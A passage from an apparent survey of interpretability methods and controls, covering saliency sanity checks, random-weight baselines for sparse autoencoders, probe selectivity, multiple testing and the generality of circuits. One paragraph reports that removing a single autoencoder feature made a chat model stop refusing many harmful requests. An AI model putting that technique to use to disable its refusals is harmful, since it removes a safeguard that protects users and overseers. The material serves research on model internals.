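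Plain gradient maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the output, changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, produced nearly the same map even when every weight was random. Such a map can't help debug a network, because a broken network would produce it too. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained model.

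Some methods gave a mixed result. Integrated gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the input, so the shape of the image appears in the map whatever the gradient is. Someone judging the maps by eye would have missed the effect of randomizing the network, because a bird was still visible after several blocks had become random. But the maps also mark whether each pixel counts for or against the answer, and when Adebayo and colleagues took this into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

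"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether saliency maps change when networks are trained on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training examples but did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient maps differed from those of normally trained networks, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. If a method produces the same map of a CT scan after the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

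*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the results depend on the test images. When an image contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of that object because there is little else to mark. The paper therefore uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it marked the relevant object for the trained network and gave visibly different maps for a random one. On ordinary photographs, however, users still can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything.

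### Sparse autoencoders in random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same control to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. To score a feature, they had a language model describe it from passages that activate it. They then gave the model new passages with certain words marked, and had it use the description to judge which markings were correct.

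In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Heap and colleagues also ran a more extreme control that replaced each word's input with fresh noise every time the word appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance, so the scoring procedure doesn't give everything a high score.

The difference between these two controls supports a defense of sparse autoencoders. A random network still receives real text. The word "serendipitous" is rare and always enters the network as the same list of numbers, and random layers may largely preserve that pattern. If they do, an autoencoder that finds a feature for "serendipitous" has described the random network correctly, even though the network never learned that feature. On this view, the autoencoder works, but its score can't be used to tell what a model has learned from what it received as input.

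Another measure in the same study, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, did distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract, while in random models features mostly kept responding to one word or a few. The similarity in scores also has exceptions. Random versions of small Pythia models scored relatively low, and earlier researchers found a clear gap between trained and random transformers with only one layer. Autoencoders also recovered far more meaningful structure from models trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be rare in the way that most words are.

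A method can also pass this control outright. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in a model's activations, without training an autoencoder. In untrained versions of the open models Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, none of 175 features reached the score required to count as discoverable, but 11 did in an untrained Mistral 7B. In the untrained Mistral, a search without predefined features found one candidate, which responded to "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding".

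Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. They froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

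These autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on the standard measures. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single feature, 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts, and 0.79 against 0.85 for reconstruction.

The closest matches mostly came from the milder version, whose directions were only partly random because they had plenty of room to learn. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could turn by up to about 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target at right angles to the starting point. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of the main model studied typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the decoder or encoder was completely frozen, reconstruction fell to about 0.6.

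The concept detection result is harder to explain away. At one setting, an autoencoder with completely frozen random directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. It had 73,728 features, and the test picked the best one for each concept, so some features were bound to match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not a judgment of sparse autoencoders.

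They also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%.

### Random labels for probes

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can succeed by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can perform by memorising. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

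For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag. If "dog" drew tag 12, it kept tag 12 in every sentence. Nothing about English predicts these tags, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call a probe selective if it does well on the real task and badly on the control task:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

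| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units learns arbitrary tags almost as well, so its real-tag accuracy of 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Reducing it to 10 hidden units barely lowered its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, a popular way to discourage memorisation by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably make the probe more selective.

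Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about the model. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). The probes may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes words easier to identify, which helps a probe memorise. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

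The method assumes that a good score on random tags reflects the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case that challenges this. A probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the same paper indicated the opposite. A model's activations usually identify the current word, and a method that uses the model well may exploit this on any task, even a meaningless one. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt a probe's result, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks the property.

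Selectivity remains in use, and newer studies adapt the random labels to rule out specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels, and position can't account for their average lead in AUC of about 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model.

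### Random directions and off-target effects

Steering needs its own control, because a large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four open language models towards or away from seven behaviours, including flattery and refusing requests. Raj compared each steering direction with three kinds of substitute:

- random directions of the same length
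- directions computed from the same examples after shuffling their labels
- directions matched to the real one by how much they changed the model's output on unrelated text

The real directions changed the intended behaviour substantially more than any of the substitutes did. Matching the substitutes to the real directions by their effect on unrelated text is particularly useful, because two directions of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts.

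Even a direction that passes these controls may change more than researchers intended. Raj set limits on how far steering could reduce a model's accuracy on three general benchmarks, chose the strongest setting within each limit, and then tested it on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% for three points and 76.8% for five. Settings that stayed within the limits could still damage abilities that the benchmarks didn't cover.

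These side effects make a steered model less useful, and they are also evidence against a claim about its mechanism. If certain features represent the country a city is in, changing them should not affect the model's answer about which language people speak there. RAVEL, which Korznikov and colleagues used to test fact editing, checks this by replacing some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

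An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, because it never changes the target but also never disturbs anything else. Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders with completely frozen random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, which is closer to 0.5 than to the 0.72 to 0.74 of the fully trained ones. However, autoencoders with a milder version of this restriction matched the trained ones and reached 0.78 at one setting.

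### The dead salmon and multiple testing

Researchers who search thousands of components will find some that look important by chance. Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain scans. Bennett, Baird and colleagues demonstrated it in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* by scanning a dead salmon while they showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. Without correction for multiple comparisons, their analysis found apparent activity in the salmon's brain.

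A typical scan contains about 130,000 small volumes, and researchers commonly test tens of thousands of them for a change in activity. Bennett and colleagues used a common threshold, under which a volume with no real change has a 0.1% chance of appearing active. They found an active cluster in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. When they corrected for the number of tests, both clusters disappeared, even at much looser thresholds. About a quarter of the relevant studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 made no such correction.

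The same arithmetic applies to a neural network. Suppose researchers test 1,000 components for a link to deception, none of which has one, and accept any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. They should expect 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^1000, which is almost exactly 1. A researcher who presents only the five most striking components could easily write a convincing paper, even though none of them is linked to deception.

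The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, in this case 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005. The chance of even one false positive across all 1,000 tests is then at most 5%. The drawback is that real effects also have to meet the stricter threshold. Suppose that 40 of the components do have a link to deception, and that the original test would detect 80% of them. If the test statistic follows a bell curve, the results are roughly as follows:

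| Threshold | Real links found (out of 40) | Expected false positives (out of 960) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 32 | 48 |
| 0.00005 | 4 | 0.05 |

Most of the 80 discoveries made without the correction are false. Researchers who apply it can trust what they find, but they miss nine out of ten real links. Methods that control the false discovery rate offer a compromise by keeping the expected share of false results among the discoveries below a chosen level, such as 5%. They usually find more real effects than the correction does.

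*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies this approach to sparse autoencoders, which may have 32,000 features. Testing each one at the 5% level could produce 1,600 false positives. The paper uses knockoffs, a technique that creates a decoy for each feature. The decoy has the same statistical relationships with the other features but no link of its own to the outcome. Researchers keep a feature only if it predicts the outcome sufficiently better than its decoy, and they use the decoys that predict it better than their features to estimate how many discoveries are false.

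Bennett and colleagues also describe a related mistake that none of these corrections fixes. If researchers pick the components with the largest effects and report those effects from the same data, the figures will be too high, because the selection favours components whose measured effects were raised by chance. Researchers can avoid this by choosing components on one half of the data and measuring their effects on the other.

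### Comparing a model with many random copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has its own dead salmons, which it defines as cases where researchers run a full analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders have both produced examples. So have complex mappings, which Sutter and colleagues used to match randomly initialized Pythia models perfectly to an algorithm.

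Correcting for the number of tests removes some of these results. It doesn't help when a random network gives a large effect that really is better than chance, so the paper proposes a direct comparison. Researchers run the same analysis on the trained model and on B random versions of it, and calculate:

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high as the trained model) / (B + 1)

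If the trained model beats all 100 random versions, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven of them do at least as well, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Twenty random versions are enough to get p just below 0.05 if the trained model beats them all.

The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer. But the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random versions of BERT at any layer, although the difference tended to grow in later layers. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions.

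The comparison with random layers measures what the trained model adds to the information already in its input. Guessing is too weak a standard for that, because a review that contains "awful" is probably negative, and random layers can pass that word along. These results therefore don't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment or grammar.

A control treats any information left in the randomised model as already available, so it matters which parts are randomised. Another experiment in the paper tests how well probes can predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. It randomises the model's layers but keeps its embeddings, the learned lists of numbers that represent each word at the start. Probes on the embeddings alone explain about 45% of the variation in location. This falls to about 38% by the end of the random layers, but rises slightly with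 the trained layers. Most of the location information that the probes find is therefore already in the embeddings. But training also produces the embeddings, so this doesn't show that the model learned no geography.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

Circuits also need a comparison with chance, since a large enough random part of a model will do some of the task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested six published circuits. Two were synthetic circuits that Tracr had written into a transformer's weights. The other four came from trained models and included the IOI circuit and one that GPT-2 Small uses to complete phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The remaining two, from small toy models, continue repeated sequences (induction) and predict variable names in Python documentation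 (docstring).

The three strictest tests compare each circuit with an ideal:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs. Shi and colleagues allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: once researchers remove the circuit, the rest of the model's performance on an input should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. For comparison, Shi and colleagues added random connections to the circuit and measured the effect of taking them out again, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections tested.

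| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (years) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The results on synthetic circuits, which researchers know to be correct, suggest that the tests are sensible. But a circuit passes the equivalence or independence test whenever the test finds no significant departure from the ideal, which would also happen if the test had too little data. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss a real departure.

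Failing the equivalence test is also weaker evidence against a circuit than it seems, because a circuit that does slightly worse than the model on nearly every input will fail, however small the difference. All four circuits did well when Shi and colleagues tested only whether they were better than random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits matched the full model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the other two matched it significantly better than random circuits containing 30%.

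They also compared the damage from removing each circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits were drawn from the whole model, and so could overlap with the circuit being tested, this held for every circuit except the docstring circuit.

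In their minimality tests, Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit, with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model. Every head in the IOI circuit had passed Wang and colleagues' minimality test, but in that test Wang and colleagues could first remove other heads that might back up the one being tested. Shi and colleagues tested single connections with the rest of the circuit in place, so a backup connection may look useless.

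### How many controls a study needs

Each control rules out a particular alternative explanation, and researchers can't run one for an explanation they haven't thought of. The twelve neurons Yavuz studied for questions about capital cities easily passed a comparison with random neurons, and failed only when Yavuz swapped in activations from other questions. The first control was sound, but a study that stopped there would have reached the wrong conclusion.

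*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state which controls they used and which alternative explanations they have not ruled out. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them. Controls rarely require too much compute to run, because researchers can shuffle labels or re-randomise part of a network without retraining it, even for large models.

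Case-focused studies need some of these controls regardless of what they claim about the model. They should check for off-target effects, since removing a bias is of little use if it also ruins the model's arithmetic. If they try many features or settings, they also need to account for multiple testing, usually by retesting the best one on fresh data. If they attribute the result to their choice of components, they should compare it with a random choice of the same size. For SHIFT, that would mean switching off 55 randomly selected features and checking whether the biography classifier still improves.

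Controls with random weights or random labels matter less if the only claim is that a method works. A company that wants to catch scams has no reason to care whether its probe relies on something the model learned or on the words in the message. The difference becomes important when researchers use the probe's success as evidence about the model, as Marks recommends.

In studies of whether explanations help people, the explanation may act as a placebo. Suppose recruiters checking a classifier's labels for biographies catch more mistakes when they see saliency maps. The experimenters could show another group maps from a random network. If that group does equally well, the maps may have helped only by making people read the biographies more carefully.

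## Generality: whether a finding holds for other inputs, models and runs

A finding can pass every control and still hold only for the inputs, the model and the run that produced it. Researchers who want to rely on it elsewhere need to check four separate things. The examples below concern a scam filter built from a model's features and a claim that one of those features responds to doctors.

| Does it hold | Case-focused result | Model-focused claim |
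|---|---|---|
| on other inputs? | The filter still beats the best baseline on new kinds of scam. | The feature still responds to doctors in novels and news reports. |
| in other models? | The same recipe gives a gain with another company's model. | Other models have a feature that does the same job. |
| when researchers run the method again? | A filter built from a newly trained sparse autoencoder works as well. | A newly trained autoencoder finds the feature again. |
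| in models of realistic size? | The gain survives in the large model that the company uses. | Large models represent doctors in the same way. |

Not every study needs all four. A company that uses only one model needs its filter to work on next month's messages, but not with other models. A claim about one model can be true even if no other model works that way, though researchers would then have to start again with each new model.

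### What 1, 10 and 100 successes show

Suppose a steering direction works on some share p of the prompts that users send, and researchers test it on n of those prompts chosen at random. The chance that it works every time is p multiplied by itself n times. If that chance is below 5%, a perfect score would be surprising, so a perfect score makes such a low p implausible:

lowest plausible success rate = 0.05^(1/n)

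| Result | Lowest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 case | 5% |
| 10 successes in 10 cases | 74% |
| 100 successes in 100 cases | 97% |

One success shows that the direction works at least sometimes, but almost nothing more. Ten successes with no failures are much more informative, but the direction could still fail on a quarter of prompts. A few failures lower the plausible success rate considerably. The lowest plausible rate is 49% with 8 successes out of 10, and 72% with 80 out of 100.

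The calculation depends on random selection. Suppose the direction works on only 10% of prompts, and the researchers try 100 and publish ten successes. They would have about a 55% chance of finding at least ten. If they had chosen ten prompts at random, the chance of ten successes would have been one in ten billion. Ten successes on random prompts therefore favour a success rate of 90% over one of 10% by a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 billion. When the ten are hand-picked from 100 attempts, the ratio is less than 2. Readers who see only the ten examples can't tell how they were chosen.

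The cases also have to be independent. A hundred sentences from one template may succeed or fail together, and then they provide little more evidence than one sentence would. Testing many inputs on one model also doesn't show whether a finding holds for other models. Wang and colleagues used 100,000 sentences, but they tested only GPT-2 Small.

Testing on only some of the examples can make a result look better or worse than it is. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) describe an AI research agent that reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit. The agent had used only a subset of the examples, and when they repeated the analysis on the full data, the correlation was 0.72. Readers could not have known from the agent's report that the full data would give a higher score.

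### Other inputs

Researchers often work out what a neuron does by reading the sentences that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that this can be badly misleading because the pattern in those sentences can change with the dataset. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels were about someone taking an object out of a pocket or a case.

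The same thing happened with randomly chosen neurons. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Random directions in the activations produced patterns about as often as neurons did.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to two facts about BERT. Sentences from different datasets occupy different regions of its activation space, and sentences close together in that space tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to come from one small neighbourhood of whichever dataset the researchers use, and to resemble one another. Some of the patterns reflect a trend within one dataset. In each dataset, for 23% to 30% of the pairs of a neuron and a word, the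 word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4% of pairs showed such a trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia question data, barely more than the roughly 6% expected if the two datasets were unrelated.

Someone could still use neuron 221 to find Quora questions about songs. The label fails only as a claim about BERT, or when someone uses the neuron on other text.

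Sparse autoencoders also depend on the text used to train them. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two on the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one with web text and one with chat conversations. They tested how well each captured a direction in the activations that other researchers had found to control whether the model refuses a request. The autoencoder trained on chats captured this direction well. The one trained on web text mostly missed it, and needed more than 32 of its features to approximate the direction better than a single feature from the other autoencoder did.

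When Kissane and colleagues removed the chat autoencoder's best feature from the model's activations, the model stopped refusing many of 100 harmful requests. The effect was slightly larger than that of removing the original refusal direction. The closest feature in the web autoencoder seemed to respond to harmful subjects in general and worked less well. Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for one of the autoencoder's 32,768 features to represent them.

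The standard scores barely revealed this problem, since the two autoencoders explained 81% and 75% of the variance in the activations on chat data. The choice of model didn't explain the problem either. An autoencoder trained on chats with activations from the base model, which had not yet been trained as a chatbot, captured the refusal direction better than one trained on web text with the chat model's activations. Kissane and colleagues trained only one autoencoder on each dataset for each model, so chance may account for some of the difference. Still, they became much less hopeful that researchers could train an autoencoder once and reuse it for any purpose. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* also found that features indicating whether a question is answerable transferred inconsistently to other domains.

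Even a direction that works on average may fail on particular inputs. Lee and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues (2025) showing that the effects of steering vary widely between inputs, and that it sometimes fails or has unintended effects. Refusal may be an easier case. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering with any of several refusal directions made a model refuse more often across datasets, including on harmless prompts. The choice of direction had little effect on how often the model refused but more on how it refused, for example by citing a policy or by saying that it needed more information. An average refusal rate would not show those differences.

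Researchers face a similar problem when they vary the wording or difficulty of a task and look for a circuit for each version. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits for variants of the same task shared on average 30% to 66% of their most important connections, depending on the task, the model and what was varied. Low overlap alone is weak evidence of different mechanisms, since Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different connections could be interchangeable. But some of the circuits in the 2026 study did not transfer between variants. On one version of a task that requires Qwen2.5-7B to keep track of which things go together, the circuit found on that version had a faithfulness of 93%, while a circuit found on another version had a faithfulness of 39%. Researchers can tell whether two circuits are interchangeable only by running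 each one on the other's inputs.

### Other models

Before researchers can say whether another model has the same mechanism, they have to decide what "the same" means. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five possible senses:

- Function: some component in each model does the same job.
- Position: the components are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
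- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Relation: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configuration: they correspond to a similar region or structure in the weights.

Trott tested two of these senses on the easiest comparison, between models with the same design and training data but different random starting points. Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the previous word or word fragment, using nine versions of each of four Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Such heads appeared at around the 1,000th training step in nearly every version, but their position varied much more. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that the heads that help Pythia-14M work out the meaning of ambiguous words also develop consistently across versions but appear in different layers. A claim that names a particular head may therefore be false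 even of a retrained copy of the model, though another head in the copy may do the same thing.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) came to a similar conclusion about whole circuits in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They tracked how Pythia models did four simple tasks, including the one about Mary and John, over 300 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of training. The heads doing a given job sometimes changed. In Pythia-160M, one name mover head took on its role after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost it at 30 billion. The main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" faded late in training, just as another took over.

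The algorithm for choosing the right name was much more stable. Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step depended on the expected heads, as a share of the effect of removing everything that could influence that step. For the last step, in which heads raise the right name's score or lower the wrong one's, the share stayed above 70%. The pattern was similar in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with small differences. For example, Pythia-160M's circuit lacked one group of heads. Heads that lower the scores of names already in the text worked against the right answer in GPT-2 Small, but helped in Pythia by lowering the wrong name's score.

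All of these models came from one family and learned from the same data. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three models from different families or designs, each using about a billion parameters at a time. OLMoE differs most, because it sends each word through only a few of its many subnetworks. Xu picked heads by what they attend to, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy on the name task, in percentage points:

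| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that attend to the previous word | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Heads that attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different group mattered most in each model. Among the twelve combinations of four tasks and three models, no two had both the same most important group and an effect of similar size.

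Different tests may explain why Xu's result appears to directly contradict that of Tigges and colleagues, whose models included Pythia 1B. Tigges and colleagues isolated each group of heads' contribution to one step. Xu removed a whole group at once, which can hide the group's role if other heads take over, as they did for the name movers in GPT-2 Small. Xu found signs of the same redundancy in Pythia 1B, where removing the name movers together with the heads that attend to the repeated name cut accuracy from 90% to 38% and made the model prefer the wrong name.

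The choice of score also matters. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the repeated name left accuracy unchanged but reduced the right name's lead from 3.95 to 0.95. Xu also reports that GPT-2 Small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% on very similar ones. The two set-ups must differ in some way, so comparing Xu's results with earlier ones requires caution. Xu's results are good evidence that a method that identifies the important heads in one model can pick unimportant ones in another, but weaker evidence that the models use different algorithms.

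Some kinds of finding may transfer between models better than others. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured the similarity of activations across models on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity was 0.875 before the models settle on an answer and 0.274 afterwards. The paper infers that findings about how models process their input should carry over to other models more often than findings about how they reason. This is plausible, but similar activations don't guarantee similar mechanisms. The paper itself found that features the models shared did not affect their answers.

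### Running the method again

A method may give different results on the same model and data. For example, training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and matched each feature in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in another. They counted a feature as shared if both the pattern that activates it and the direction it adds to the reconstruction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its counterpart.

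Two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. Two trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger autoencoders reduced it. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent than the then-standard type.

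Many of the unshared features had convincing descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to fragments inside longer words. A convincing description therefore doesn't indicate that another run would find the feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives one useful way of dividing up a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

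Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the features that don't recur. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were near this average. Many recurred in almost every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. The average is higher than the figure for Llama, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller autoencoders on smaller models agree more. The GPT-2 autoencoders had only 16,384 features.

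Switching off stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions considerably more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial things such as punctuation or parts of words. Taken together, however, they covered much the same region of the activation space in each run, though each run divided it up differently. Two runs can therefore produce different unstable features without either set being wrong.

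These results suggest different remedies for the two kinds of study. A model-focused researcher can restrict a claim to features that recur, or make it about the whole region instead of one feature. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders from the features that recurred most often across runs, and these reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary ones. A case-focused researcher may not mind if each run finds different features, provided they do the job equally well, but checking this takes more than one run. The 55 features that SHIFT switched off in the biography classifier came from one set of autoencoders, so averaging the gain over several sets would give a fairer estimate.

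Circuit finding can look stable or unstable depending on what researchers compare. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, ran one method with three seeds on two tasks in several model families. The components in the resulting circuits overlapped by 80% to 92%, but the circuits' measured quality depended on the test. A Pythia-1.4B circuit for the name task scored 0.91 on a test that patches activations and 0.54 on a stricter one that sets everything outside the circuit to zero. *CircuitKIT* notes that circuit finding worked in every model by the patching test but would count as a failure on Google's Gemma model by the zeroing test.

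Makou and colleagues compared individual connections instead, and found that circuits changed noticeably from run to run, even with words of the same frequency. Because the different versions performed the same computation, the researchers recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. They also show how a coarser comparison can hide the variation. Keeping every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, and not only those the method selected, can raise the circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so much of the accuracy can come from the extra connections.

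### Reproducing published claims

Repeating someone else's analysis is harder than repeating one's own. Bai and colleagues built an AI agent that reruns interpretability research from its code and data, and applied it to 30 projects, ten by humans and twenty by AI agents. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. Most of the failures were problems running the code, such as missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape, and don't show that the conclusions were false. The rate is also high partly because Bai and colleagues ran the evaluation three times and recorded a failure if any run found one.

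The agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts identified, and 51 that they had missed. When it could read the report but not the code, it agreed with the experts much less often. Carefully reading a report without its code is evidently a poor way to find out whether an interpretability result will hold up.

A reproduction is more demanding if nobody can use the original code. In August 2026, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, described an AI system that designs and runs its own interpretability experiments. They gave it one claim from each of 16 recent papers, on subjects ranging from emotion to multi-agent safety, and denied it access to the papers and their code. Human experts then graded its work:

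| What the experts graded | Mechanist's score |
|---|---|
| Use of data | 87.2% |
| Experimental design | 83.3% |
| Execution | 92.2% |
| Analysis of results | 86.5% |

Mechanist scored roughly 9 to 13 percentage points higher than Claude Code, a general programming agent, and 31 to 38 points higher than an earlier system called AI Scientist. Its lowest average was 67.4%, on safety.

These scores measure how well Mechanist conducted the experiments, not how many of the 16 claims were true. The graders accepted a result that differed from the original paper's if Mechanist explained the difference plausibly, so it could score highly on a claim that failed to replicate. The exercise shows that AI systems can now carry out most of an independent replication, including choosing the method. A replication with different methods tests much more than a rerun of the same code, which would repeat any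 mistake in the original design.

### Toy models and realistic size

Most of the mechanisms that researchers have described in detail come from small models doing simple tasks. Orgad and colleagues point out that many studies cover only how a model predicts a single next word, so their findings may not transfer to the long answers people use models to write. The tasks are also a selected sample. Tigges and colleagues chose theirs because even small models could do them, and they think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow a greater variety of algorithms, would show less consistency.

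Case-focused gains can shrink as models get larger, even when the mechanism persists. In one of its own investigations, Mechanist studied how Pythia models distinguish facts from what someone in a story believes, and found attention heads for each in both Pythia-1B and Pythia-2.8B. Strengthening the appropriate heads while the models answered questions produced a net gain of 15.3% in a model with 410 million parameters, 8.8% with 1 billion and 3.5% with 2.8 billion. This still beat a hint in the prompt at every size, but someone who had tested only the smallest model would have expected a far larger benefit from the larger models.

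Other findings hold up better. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) measured which sparse autoencoder features stay active when a sentence changes in various ways. In Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, changing the script preserved more features than changing the language. The order was the same in Llama 3.1 8B, although the overlap in active features was lower throughout.

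The case for toy models is that researchers can understand only small systems completely. Nanda and colleagues could test their addition network on every possible input, and Méloux and colleagues could list every valid explanation of their XOR network, but nobody can do either for a language model. Complete knowledge is particularly useful for exposing a method's failures, because researchers who know the right answer can be sure that the method is at fault. A success is less informative, since a method may work only because the network is so simple.

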